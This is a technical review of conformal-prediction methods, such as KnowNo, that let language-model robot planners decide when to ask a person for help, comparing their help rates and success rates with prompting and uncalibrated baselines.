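# How Often Conformal Robot Planners Ask for Help, Compared with Prompting, Entropy and Uncalibrated Cutoffs

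## How a robot planner decides to ask for help, and how its asking is scored

A language-model planner is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary words and works out what a robot should do next. The language model gives the planner a good deal of common sense, but a characteristic error is to produce a fluent, definite plan when the instruction left open what the person wanted. Many such planners can therefore ask the person a question instead. Deciding when to ask is difficult, because a robot that never asks will sometimes do the wrong thing and one that asks about everything saves little work.

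One family of planners decides when to ask using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a cutoff on the model's confidence. The options above the cutoff include the right one at a rate the user has chosen in advance. Other planners prompt the model to judge its own certainty, or use a hand-picked cutoff. Comparing them means counting how often the robot asks, how often it ends up doing the right thing, and how many of its questions were useful. Most of the founding measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and used Google's PaLM-2L or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The planner from those years is still the usual point of reference. For example, *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026), which concerns robots that search for objects, opens its review of ambiguous instructions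 with it.

### Five lettered options

In the standard example, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both bowls, but the person means the plastic one, and the metal one could wreck the microwave or start a fire. The group, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, built a planner for cases like this called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know".

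KnowNo first gives the model a text description of the scene, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal bowl there. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and letters them A to E. It then asks the model to name the correct option with a single letter. To get the confidence scores, the planner uses the probability the model gave each of the five letters as the next piece of text, rather than the letter it chose, and scales these probabilities to add up to one.

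The planner uses the probability of each option's letter, rather than of a full sentence such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. A long sentence therefore scores low merely for being long, whereas a letter is always one piece. Sentences that mean the same thing also split the probability between them. Ren and colleagues ran the same calibration on whole-sentence probabilities in a simulated tabletop world. On instructions with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help in every task, compared with 79% of tasks with letters. A standard correction for sentence length made no difference there. On instructions that used odd names for objects and colours, the robot asked in 32% of tasks with raw sentence probabilities and 18% with letters.

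The planner drops every option that scores below the cutoff, and the remaining options form the prediction set. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the person the options in the set, usually reworded as a natural question, and the person picks one. If "an option not listed here" is in the set and is the right choice, the person supplies the missing action. If the right choice is not in the set, the person halts the robot and the task counts as a failure.

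### Where the cutoff comes from

The cutoff depends on a calibration set, which is a collection of tasks from the same source as those the robot will face, each labelled with the action the person wanted. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and report about an hour and a half of labelling for single-step tasks. The planner runs the model on each task and looks up its confidence score for the right action. The nonconformity score is one minus that confidence score. A confidence of 0.95 gives a nonconformity score of 0.05, and a confidence of 0.10 gives 0.90, so a high nonconformity score means the model did badly.

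The user now picks ε, the share of tasks that may fail; 1 − ε is the target success level. With N calibration tasks, sort the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest nonconformity score,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. In a new task, the prediction set contains every option whose confidence score is at least 1 − q̂.

With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the 341st smallest nonconformity score sets the cutoff. If that score is 0.79, an option stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.21.

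The 85% figure follows from where the new task's nonconformity score would rank among the 400 calibration scores. The robot can't compute that score because it doesn't know the intended action, but if the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is therefore 341/401, slightly over 0.85, and whenever this happens, the intended action clears the cutoff. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) state the general result in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Coverage, the share of tasks in which the prediction set contains the intended action, is at least 1 − ε and, leaving ties aside, at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1). In the example, these bounds are 0.85 and about 0.8525.

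The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the prediction sets are then larger. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets are then random selections of options, just large enough to include the right one as often as promised. A robot with a large set has to ask for help, so conformal prediction holds the success rate fixed while the help rate depends on the quality of the scores.

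Overconfidence is especially harmful because it can lower the cutoff for every task. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to a wrong action and 0.02 to the right one in 60 of the 400 calibration tasks. Those 60 tasks have the highest scores in the sorted list, so the 341st score is 0.98 and the cutoff falls to 0.02. Almost any option then passes, even in tasks where the model was right. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes this pattern in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Querying these models directly for the likelihood of each option gives overconfident scores, calibration compensates with overly large sets, and the robot asks for help too often.

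Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that if the confidence scores are true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage gives smaller sets on average. That is a strong assumption for a language model. Smaller sets also don't necessarily mean fewer questions, because the robot interrupts the person once whether a set has two options or five. Ren and colleagues leave the direct goal of producing as many one-option sets as possible to future work.

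### One calibration set, used for good

The 85% above is an average over both the new tasks a robot might face and the sets of 400 tasks that might have been drawn for calibration. A household robot keeps a single calibration set, and the guarantee for that situation comes from Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Across possible calibration sets, the planner's true coverage follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the curve centres on 0.85, so nearly half of all possible calibration sets leave the robot somewhat below its target. One in a hundred leaves it below about 0.81.

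KnowNo insures against a bad draw. The user accepts a small probability δ that the calibration set is misleading (Ren and colleagues take δ = 0.01), and the planner calibrates with a stricter working error level ε̂ in place of ε. It picks ε̂ so that

Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v) ≥ 1 − ε, with v = ⌊(N + 1) ε̂⌋,

where Beta⁻¹(δ; …) is the value that coverage falls below with probability δ, and the lower half-brackets mean rounding down. For N = 400, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, the largest v that works is 44, which puts ε̂ at about 0.11. The cutoff now comes from the 357th smallest nonconformity score instead of the 341st. That score is normally higher, so the cutoff is lower, more options survive and the robot asks more often. Expected coverage rises to about 89%, and the four percentage points above the target are, in effect, an insurance premium that the person pays in extra questions. A larger calibration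 set would make it cheaper; Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes. Even then the promise concerns the average over all tasks and not each type of task separately.

In a task with several steps, what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two, so the steps are not independent draws and the simple argument fails. Ren and colleagues instead treat the whole task as one example and give it the lowest score that any of its right actions received. If the right actions in a three-step task got 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the task's score is 0.3. The planner computes one cutoff from these minimum scores and applies it at every step, and the guarantee then covers the entire sequence. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses the same construction. The drawback is that the hardest step lowers the cutoff for the easy steps too.

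The other extension handles instructions with several good answers. If the person wants a soda and would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite, calibration uses whichever of the two the model scored higher. The set must include that option but can leave out the other, so fetching the Coke without asking is not an error.

### The planners on the other side of the comparison

Ren and colleagues set KnowNo against five simpler rules, and later studies reuse several of them.

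Simple Set uses the same letter scores. It adds options to the set from the highest score down until their scores sum to more than the target success level. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this would be the natural method if the scores were perfect probabilities, but that it fails to give the promised coverage in practice because real models' scores are only rough estimates of those probabilities.

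KnowNo and Simple Set can lead to different decisions from the same scores. Suppose the five options score 0.78, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. With the cutoff of 0.21 from the worked example, KnowNo keeps only the first option, so the robot acts. Simple Set at a level of 0.85 also includes the second option, because the first option's 0.78 is below that level and the two together reach 0.90. Its set then holds two options, so the robot asks for help, even though the second option's score is only 0.12.

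KnowNo can also ask when Simple Set does not. Suppose the overconfident model, whose cutoff had fallen to 0.02, gives scores of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. KnowNo keeps three options and asks, while Simple Set keeps only the first and acts. Which rule asks more therefore depends on the model and the level. The same nominal level of 0.85 can also produce quite different success rates under the two rules, so a fair comparison of help rates has to hold actual success fixed.

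Ensemble Set keeps the adding-up rule but scores the options differently. It asks the model the letter question 20 times, each time with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt, and scores each option by how often the model picks it. This takes 20 times the computation, and an option the model never picks scores zero.

Prompt Set and Binary do without numerical scores. In Prompt Set, the model sees the lettered options and lists the ones that could be correct, following a few examples of such lists; the robot asks if the list has more than one entry. In Binary, the model names one action and then labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain", and "Uncertain" triggers the question. The person gets no shortlist to choose from. Neither rule has a dial: a user who wants 95% success instead of 85% has nothing to turn except the wording of the prompt. No Help, finally, always takes the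 top-scoring option and never asks, which makes it a measure of how far the model gets alone. (Planners that ask when the entropy of the scores, a measure of their spread, passes a hand-set limit do have a dial, but no calibration behind it.)

Prompting can involve more than asking for a one-word label. In *Interactively Robot Action Planning with Uncertainty Analysis and Active Questioning* (Hori, Suzuki and Ogata, 2023), GPT-4 drafted a cooking plan, analysed in writing what information was missing, asked the person questions and revised the plan, repeating this until it had nothing more to add. It asked 2.66 questions on average for "Make scrambled egg" and "Cut carrots", with three runs each. Some questions were useful, such as where the eggs were, but one was about what type of egg to use, which hardly matters for scrambled eggs. The paper also reports that the model assumed some crucial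 information without asking. Six runs are only an illustration, but they include both errors that a scoring system has to catch, asking unnecessary questions and failing to ask necessary ones.

### What gets counted

This literature defines "success" generously. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) count a planner as successful when its predicted actions include the one the user intended, even if it hasn't picked that action out. Finishing the task then depends on a person who always answers correctly, an assumption that Ren and colleagues state openly. Under this assumption, every question whose options include the right answer counts as a success. Ren and colleagues also separate plan success, which means choosing the right action, from task success, which requires the robot to carry the action out physically, so dropping a bowl lowers only the task success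 rate.

A planner can therefore get a perfect score by asking about everything, so a success rate means little without the help rate. Before any fine-tuning, the small model used by Wang and colleagues (Google's Gemma3-1B) was so confidently wrong that calibration kept all six possible actions at every step. As a result, the robot always asked for help, and coverage was 100%.

Even together, these two measures miss some faults. If the person says "bring me the soda" and the prediction set holds Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot asks and scores a success, even though the apple should not be an option. Liang and colleagues added several measures for such faults. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pairs ambiguous kitchen instructions with unambiguous ones, adds others. The table lists all the measures. Its last column matters as much as the middle one because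 the measures have different denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, or success rate | Tasks whose prediction set contains the intended action | All tasks |
| Plan success | Tasks in which the robot ends up with the right action, after help if it asked | All tasks |
| Task success | Tasks in which it also carries the action out | All tasks |
| Help rate | Tasks (or steps) in which the robot asks | All tasks (or steps) |
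| Over-ask rate | Unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks anyway | Unambiguous tasks |
| Overstep rate | Tasks in which the robot acts without asking and is wrong | Tasks in which it acts without asking |
| Exact set rate | Prediction sets that match the valid actions exactly | All tasks |
| Non-compliant or unsafe contamination rate | Prediction sets with an option that departs from the instruction, or a potentially unsafe one | All prediction sets |
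| Unsafe rate | Tasks in which the planner is certain of an unsafe action | All tasks |
| Verification rate (Wang and colleagues) | Tasks planned without a single question | All tasks |
| Intent coverage rate (Ivanova and colleagues) | Key words of the intended action that appear in the prediction set | All such key words |
| Correct help rate (Ivanova and colleagues) | Tasks in which the choice to ask or not is the right one | Tasks of one ambiguity type |
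| Set size correctness (Ivanova and colleagues) | Options shared by the prediction set and the correct set | Options in either set |
| Ambiguity differentiation (Ivanova and colleagues) | Pairs in which the ambiguous version gets the larger prediction set | All pairs |

The overstep rate is the easiest to misread because it counts mistakes only as a share of the tasks in which the planner acts without asking for help. Suppose two planners are each given 200 tasks. The first asks for help in 180, acts alone in the other 20 and gets 6 of those wrong, so its overstep rate is 30%. The second acts alone in 100 and gets 15 wrong, so its rate is 15%. The second planner has half the overstep rate but makes two and a half times as many mistakes when acting alone.

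Help rates per task are also much higher than help rates per step. If a robot asks at one step in ten, independently each time, about 65% of its ten-step tasks contain at least one question. The definition of asking also varies slightly between papers. Under KnowNo's rule, the robot asks for help whenever the set does not hold exactly one option, including when no option clears the cutoff. Liang and colleagues, like Ivanova and colleagues, count only sets with more than one option toward the help rate, so an empty set can stop the robot without being counted as a request for help.

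### The ambiguous share

A help rate of 60% might be excellent or terrible, because the right rate depends on how many of the test's tasks are ambiguous. A perfect detector asks whenever the instruction is ambiguous and acts whenever it is clear, so its help rate equals the share of ambiguous tasks. Liang and colleagues warn that a low help rate "does not necessarily indicate good performance".

Ivanova and colleagues count 170 ambiguous tasks among the 300 in the KnowNo dataset, or 57%. A planner that asked for help in only 40% of the 300 tasks would have to guess in at least 50 of the ambiguous ones. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on this dataset with GPT-3.5, the robot asked in 80% of tasks. Even if it asked in every ambiguous task, it also asked in clear tasks making up 23% of the total, so its over-ask rate was at least 54%. A very high help rate can also be about right. Ren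 and colleagues ran one test with a two-armed robot in which every instruction was ambiguous, typically about which arm to use, so the ideal help rate was 100%, and KnowNo asked in 92% of tasks.

A help rate that matches the share of ambiguous tasks is weak evidence that a planner asks in the right tasks. On the KnowNo dataset, a planner that asked at random 57% of the time would match that share, but it would ask needlessly in 57% of the clear tasks and act without asking in 43% of the ambiguous ones. The help rate therefore has to be reported with the over-ask and overstep rates.

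Whether a robot needs to ask also depends on who labels the instructions. Ivanova and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if some step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. But they expect the robot to ask every time only when the choice depends on the person's preference, as between a glass mug and a ceramic one. A robot told to toast bread should be able to find the toaster by itself. In their safety-minded test set, Liang and colleagues treat an instruction as unambiguous if only one of the choices is safe. Ren and colleagues say that a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave should ask which one if it sees a metal bowl and a plastic one. Under Liang and colleagues' labels, that question would count as over-asking because only one of the bowls is safe to microwave.

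## Simulated tabletop instructions: a calibrated planner against five baselines

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with the five simpler rules in a simulator. The simulated table holds three blocks and three bowls in blue, green and yellow, and a robot arm has to move one or more of these objects onto another object or to a particular side of it. Picking up and placing always worked, so the success rates depend only on the planner and the person's help.

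Each scenario begins with a precise goal, such as putting the yellow block to the left of the green bowl. A program picks the goal at random and then makes the instruction vaguer in one of three ways, each tested separately.

The attribute test uses odd names for objects and colors. A block becomes a "cube" or a "square object", a bowl becomes a "receptacle", blue becomes "navy" and yellow becomes "gold" or "orange". Most of these names still fit only one thing on the table, but "object", "item" and "thing" could mean a block or a bowl, so "the blue object" has two possible meanings.

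In the numeric test, "a few", "some", "a couple of" and "a handful of" can each mean two or three. In the spatial test, "near", "close to", "beside" and "next to" can each mean left, right, front or back. "Lateral to" means left or right, and "along the line of sight" means in front or behind.

The program draws each goal uniformly from the possible meanings of the instruction. In ordinary speech, "a couple of blocks" usually means two, but here it means three about half the time. In the numeric and spatial tests, even a robot with a perfect grasp of English would therefore have to ask or guess.

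For calibration, Ren and colleagues drew 400 scenarios from the same program. They then ran 200 trials of each method, with PaLM-2L as the language model. The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new tasks to come from the same source, which is true here by construction but might not be in a real kitchen.

### How close each method came to 85%

Ren and colleagues first set ε to 0.15 and measured how far each method's success rate was from the 85% target. KnowNo had the smallest gaps overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set, which also take a target, didn't reach it consistently. Prompt Set, Binary and No Help missed it by more. The baselines' gaps grew as the instructions became more ambiguous, from the attribute test to the spatial one.

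The largest gap Ren and colleagues quantify is Prompt Set's in the spatial test, where it succeeded in 35% of tasks, 50 percentage points short. A robot that always guessed and never asked would be right 25% of the time after a phrase with four possible directions and 50% of the time after a phrase with two, or between 30% and 33% of the time over the whole spatial test. Prompt Set could ask for help but did barely better than guessing, which suggests that its lists of possible options usually left out the direction the person meant.

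The prompt may be part of the reason. The worked examples that Ren and colleagues print for Prompt Set involve odd names for objects and colours, and none has a vague direction. If the spatial runs used the same kind of examples, the prompt contained no case in which several directions belonged on the list.

For methods with no adjustable setting, a gap shows that the user can't control the success rate. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that the method uses questions badly. A method that succeeded in 97% of tasks would have a gap of 12 points because it exceeded the 85% target.

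Some deviation is normal for KnowNo too. A planner with a true success rate of 85% will score between 80% and 90% in about 19 out of 20 runs of 200 trials. The correction for an unlucky calibration set, if it was applied here, would also raise the expected rate to about 89%.

### How much help each method needed for the same success

Ren and colleagues plotted success against help to compare help rates at equal success. They varied KnowNo's target from 75% to 99%, and the nominal level of Simple Set and Ensemble Set from 40% to 99%. Prompt Set and Binary each appear as a single point.

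Averaged over the three tests, KnowNo had a better ratio of success to help than Simple Set across the range of success levels. The difference grew with ambiguity, and the saving in help peaked at 24% at some levels. Ren and colleagues seem to mean percentage points, since they also write "14%" for a drop from 81% to 67% in their kitchen trials.

"Robots That Ask for Help" credits KnowNo's advantage to calibration, but that explanation is doubtful. Changing KnowNo's target success rate only moves the cutoff, so someone who tried every cutoff by hand, with no calibration set, would trace the same curve of success against questions asked. KnowNo's curve differs from Simple Set's because KnowNo applies a fixed cutoff to each option, while Simple Set uses a running total of the options' probabilities. Calibration is valuable because it lets the user find the point on the curve that gives 85%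 success, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed at that point.

The spatial test shows how Simple Set's adding-up rule can make the robot ask many questions and still offer incomplete lists. Suppose the model split its scores evenly among the possible directions, giving 0.25 to each of the four after "next to" and 0.50 to each of the two after "lateral to". Real scores are less even than this. At a level of 85%, Simple Set would list every possible direction and ask in every task. Lowering the level to 70% would shorten some lists to three directions and reduce the success rate, but the robot would not act alone in any task until the level fell below 50%. A fixed cutoff doesn't have to reach a set total in each task, so the robot can act alone in some tasks and offer a full list in others.

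KnowNo's measured advantage is that it gets the same number of tasks right with fewer interruptions. The 24 points do not represent a drop in unnecessary questions, because every instruction in the spatial test is ambiguous and warrants a question. Whenever KnowNo skips one, it is guessing.

#### Where the baselines did well

Binary did well at some success levels. Its lack of a shortlist, which Ren and colleagues consider a drawback, may help its score. When KnowNo asks for help, it fails if the right option isn't on its shortlist. Binary has no shortlist, so presumably it succeeds whenever it asks.

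Binary also achieved this with a flawed prompt. In one of Ren and colleagues' two worked examples, the instruction is to put the yellow box in front of the cyan receptacle. The sample answer puts the yellow block in front of the blue *block*, when "receptacle" should mean the bowl, and labels this plan "Certain". This looks like a mistake, and it teaches the model to label a wrong plan "Certain".

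Ensemble Set performed well at lower success levels, where it needed little help, but then stopped improving because in some scenarios none of its 20 varied prompts led the model to the correct option. Suppose the model picks "left" 15 times and "right" 5 times, but the person meant "behind". Because "behind" has a score of zero, raising the target can add "right" to the list but never "behind", so the robot asks for help more often and still fails.

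Ensemble Set used 20 times as much computation as KnowNo. It also had an advantage in its worked examples, which it drew from a pool of 20, while KnowNo and Simple Set used the same few every time. Ensemble Set differs from KnowNo in both its scores and its rule, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two accounts for its results. Ren and colleagues suggest calibrating the ensemble's scores as future work, which would be a natural test. Simple Set is the only baseline that differs from KnowNo in just one way.

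Ren and colleagues note that training could make Prompt Set and Binary stronger, and they cite earlier work in which training a model to state its certainty was effective. They tried training GPT-3, the most powerful OpenAI model that could be trained this way at the time, but it was very inaccurate on the lettered questions and overfitted even with thousands of examples. Their result is weak evidence of how a current model would perform after the same training.

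Repeating the original measurements is also difficult. The public code for the tabletop test uses GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM-2L, and Ren and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5 performs worse, largely because it is biased towards options C and D over A and B, whatever they contain. Correcting for this bias doesn't help much because the bias changes with the context.

A later comparison on the same task definitions is much less favourable to KnowNo. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) introduces CURE and scores planners by the area under the curve of success against help, where higher is better. CURE scored 0.732 and KnowNo 0.351. KnowNo's score is strangely low, because a robot that asked at random and always got a useful answer would score at least 0.5 if the curve covered every help rate from 0% to 100%. Either KnowNo's curve covered only part of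 that range or many of its questions failed, and the size of CURE's lead depends on which it was.

### Letters against whole sentences

Ren and colleagues replaced letter scores with whole-sentence scores but kept the calibration and the 85% target. All the versions have the same guarantee, so comparing them isolates the effect of score quality.

They tested both the raw sentence probability and a version corrected for length, called perplexity, which averages over the k pieces of the sentence:

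perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/k) × the sum of the logarithms of the k probabilities).

A lower perplexity means a more likely sentence. The table gives the help rate for each score, with the average number of options in the prediction set in brackets.

| Test | Variance in option length | Letter (KnowNo) | Raw sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 18% (1.18) | 32% (1.33) | 36% (1.35) |
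| Spatial | 2.81 | 69% (2.23) | 82% (2.50) | 88% (2.67) |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 79% (2.17) | 100% (4.06) | 100% (4.06) |

Scoring options by raw sentence probabilities instead of letters raised the help rate by 14 percentage points in the attribute test, 13 in the spatial test and 21 in the numeric test. A poor score can therefore increase requests for help about as much as a poor rule for deciding when to ask. In the numeric test, sentence scores eliminated only one of the five options on average, leaving four in the prediction set.

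Length distorts the raw probabilities of the numeric options. One option might be to put the yellow and blue bowls to the right of the blue block, and another to put the yellow, blue and green bowls there. The second option names an extra object, so its raw probability is normally lower, even when the person wants all three bowls moved.

Ren and colleagues report that the damage grows with the variance in option length. The prediction sets clearly fit this pattern, growing by 0.15, 0.27 and 1.89 options. The help rate fits it less clearly, because the loss is about the same in the attribute and spatial tests, although the spatial options vary nearly twice as much in length. Three tests are also very few for a correlation.

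Length can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity corrects for length, yet the robot asked slightly more often with perplexity than with raw probabilities in two of the tests and equally often in the third. Ren and colleagues suggest that the lettered question makes the model's confidence more accurate. One plausible reason is that the model sees all the options before it answers, whereas the prompt for scoring a sentence doesn't show the alternatives.

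### The fewest questions any planner could ask

Whether KnowNo's 69% help rate in the spatial test is high depends on how low the rate could go. Ren and colleagues don't calculate that minimum, but their list of phrases is enough to work it out.

A target of 85% lets the robot fail in 15% of tasks. If every question leads to success, the robot asks least often by guessing until it reaches that failure rate. If the possible directions are also equally likely, a guess fails half the time after "lateral to" and three quarters of the time after "next to", so the robot should guess on the two-direction phrases first.

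Let a be the share of all tasks in which the robot guesses between two directions, and b the share in which it guesses among four. Then

help rate = 1 − a − b, where 0.5a + 0.75b ≤ 0.15,

and a can't be larger than the share of tasks that have a two-direction phrase.

That share depends on how the program picks phrases. Ren and colleagues list four phrases with four meanings each and two phrases with two meanings each. If all six are equally common, a third of the tasks have a two-direction phrase. The robot can then use up its whole allowance by guessing between two directions in 30% of tasks, and it asks in the other 70%.

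The sample code in the paper's appendix instead picks the goal first and then a phrase that fits it. If the goal is "left", five phrases fit, and only "lateral to" narrows the choice to two directions. Two-direction phrases therefore make up a fifth of the tasks. Guessing in all of those uses 10 of the 15 percentage points of allowed failure, and the remaining 5 allow guesses in another 6.7% of tasks. The robot asks in the other 73%.

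The minimum help rate is therefore 70% to 73%, and KnowNo's measured rate was 69%. Sampling error could explain the small shortfall, since a help rate near 70% has a standard error of about three points over 200 trials. A success rate slightly under 85% would also lower the minimum.

Taken at face value, KnowNo asked about as rarely as any planner could. There are two reasons to be careful, though.

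If each option names one direction, the prediction sets need at least 2.7 options on average to include the right one in 85% of tasks, or 3.0 with the mix in the sample code. KnowNo's sets averaged 2.23, which is enough to include the right direction in at most 72% of tasks, so the actual test must have differed from this simple picture. Perhaps the model's four suggestions often left out some directions, so that "an option not listed here" stood for several at once. Or two-direction phrases may have been more common than the appendix implies; a share of about 59% would make the numbers fit. Neither change would bring the minimum help rate below 70%, because a guess would still fail at least half the time.

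The other is the safety margin in the calibration. If KnowNo really succeeded in 89% of spatial tasks, the minimum would be 78% or 79%, well above the 69% measured. Success in that run was therefore probably closer to 85%, or some of the assumptions fail. The match with the minimum is encouraging but too rough to show that KnowNo is optimal.

In the numeric test, every phrase has two meanings, so the minimum help rate at 85% success is again 70%. The margin raises that to 78%, almost exactly the 79% of tasks in which KnowNo asked for help. The margin fits this test but not the other, and the published figures aren't enough to determine why. They do show that a planner doesn't necessarily ask most often in the test whose phrases have the most possible meanings.

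A low help rate can come with a high error rate among the actions a robot takes without asking. KnowNo acted without asking in 31% of the spatial tasks, where no guess has better than an even chance of being right. Its expected overstep rate, the share of these unaided actions that were wrong, was therefore at least 50%. The method was still working as designed, because the user allowed 15% of tasks to fail and the planner used that allowance on instructions whose meaning it could only guess.

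A user who dislikes this can raise the target, but in the spatial and numeric tests, raising success by one percentage point raises the help rate by about two. The robot has to ask in at least 90% of tasks to reach 95% success, and in at least 98% to reach 99%. A better language model wouldn't change these figures, because only the person knows which meaning they intended. In the attribute test, though, most instructions have one correct reading for anyone who knows that a receptacle is a bowl, so a model with a better vocabulary could ask less and still succeed as often.

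## Real robots: calibrated and uncalibrated cutoffs compared at equal success

In the simulated tabletop tests, the arm never dropped a block and each task took a single decision. Ren and colleagues also tried KnowNo on real hardware: an arm that sorted toy food in several steps, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and a pair of arms at a shared table. In the food and kitchen trials, they compared it with Simple Set, the uncalibrated rule that uses the same confidence scores. They adjusted Simple Set's level so that both planners would choose the right action equally often and differ mainly in how much help they needed.

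| Test | Method | Target or level | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting | No Help | – | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
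| Kitchen | No Help | – | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set in both tests. The help rate is the share of steps in the food sorting test and the share of whole tasks in the kitchen test.

### Sorting food to one person's taste

The sorting arm had to put three toy foods on plates, the ones a person likes on a blue plate and the others on a green plate. Ren and colleagues invented the person, who likes 14 foods and dislikes 14 others. The person mostly likes healthy food but dislikes peaches and mangoes.

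The prompt gave the model only ten of these opinions. The person likes corn, celery, pear, peanut butter and sunny-side-up egg, and dislikes pretzels, crackers, mustard, peaches and M&M's. For the other 18 foods, the robot had to generalise or ask. Lettuce is an easy guess from celery, but mango is hard, since the person likes pears and dislikes peaches. (Ren and colleagues' sample question, "Do you like peanut butter or not?", happens to concern a food that the prompt already covers.)

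If all 28 foods came up equally often, the prompt did not cover about 64% of the items on the table, and 96% of trials had at least one such item. It is therefore unsurprising that both planners interrupted the person in nearly every trial. With 50 trials per method, the gap between 92% and 100% is four trials, which could easily be due to chance.

The step-wise rates are more informative. With one step per item, KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial and Simple Set about 2.2, so KnowNo asked roughly two fewer questions in every five trials. The per-step and per-trial rates are also consistent, since a robot that asks independently in 58% of steps would ask at least once in 93% of three-step trials.

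The items can go onto the plates in any order, so more than one action is often acceptable. The guarantee therefore also requires the person to pick the acceptable action that the model ranked highest when the robot asks for help, because the calibration assumed that sequence of actions. So Ren and colleagues list the options in order of score and ask the person to take the first acceptable one.

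### Seven kinds of kitchen request

The kitchen robot stood at a counter with three objects on it, near drawers and bins for recycling, compost and landfill. Its instructions were divided evenly among seven types. Instructions of two types were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke". For two other types, more than one object was acceptable. For example, either Red Bull or jalapeño chips would satisfy a request for "something with a kick".

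With the other three types, the robot may need to ask a question. Some instructions leave a location open, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" when there are two drawers. Some involve a possible hazard, such as putting a bowl on the stove. The rest contain a pronoun that the model has to resolve, as when the counter holds an apple and a bottle of water and the person says "it is rotten".

A robot that understood every instruction perfectly would need to ask in at most 43% (three sevenths) of these tasks, and probably fewer, since only the apple can be rotten. KnowNo asked in 67%, so at least 24 of every 100 tasks included an unnecessary question. For Simple Set, the figure is at least 38. Both planners asked too often even by Ivanova and colleagues' count of 57%, which apparently includes instructions that several objects would satisfy. In the simulator's spatial test, by contrast, KnowNo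 asked about as rarely as any planner could.

The model's top option was right in 62% of kitchen tasks. KnowNo raised the success rate to 87% by asking 67 questions per 100 tasks, or about 2.7 questions for each extra success. Simple Set needed 3.2 per extra success.

### What the matching isolates

Ren and colleagues set KnowNo's target at 75% for the food task and 85% for the kitchen task. They adjusted Simple Set's level in simulation until its planning error matched KnowNo's, which happened at 58% and 76% respectively. On hardware, the two planners' plan success rates were the same to the nearest percentage point.

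Without equal success rates, the comparison would have looked far more lopsided. At its nominal level of 75%, Simple Set asked for help on 87% of the sorting steps, 29 percentage points more than KnowNo. Ren and colleagues don't report how often it then succeeded, but the rate was presumably well above 76%, so some of the extra help would have produced extra success.

Simple Set's 58% level is also a poor guide to its success rate. To get 76% of three-step trials right, a planner has to get about 91% of steps right, if errors are independent. A 58% success rate per step would give only 20% of trials. Simple Set does better than its level partly because the last option added usually takes the running total above that level, and partly because its set needs to contain only one of several acceptable actions.

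Since both planners used the same scores and succeeded equally often, the 14-point difference comes from how each rule uses the scores to decide whether to ask. KnowNo asks less often than Simple Set when the model's doubt is spread thinly over several unlikely options, and more often when there is one serious rival. If two options score 0.77 and 0.23, Simple Set acts at its kitchen level of 0.76, while KnowNo asks at an illustrative cutoff of 0.21. When only two options have any probability, the level can be set so that both rules ask in exactly the same tasks.

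The advantage depends on the scores. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) made a similar matched comparison in a simulated room where a robot car has to predict which of five narrow hallways another car will take. The scores came from a trained prediction model, not a language model. KnowNo asked for help in 58% of trials and had 87% plan success, while Simple Set asked in 54% and had 86%. Matching the success rates meant raising Simple Set's level to 94%, whereas Ren and colleagues had lowered it, so an uncalibrated level can evidently be too low or too high.

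Lidard and colleagues also show that a calibrated cutoff doesn't necessarily lead to the fewest questions for a given set of scores. Their planner tunes the cutoff together with a "temperature", which sharpens or flattens the scores, and can limit the help rate as well as errors. It also groups predictions that call for the same robot action. It asked for help in only 27% of trials and reached 86% plan success.

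### What the matching hides

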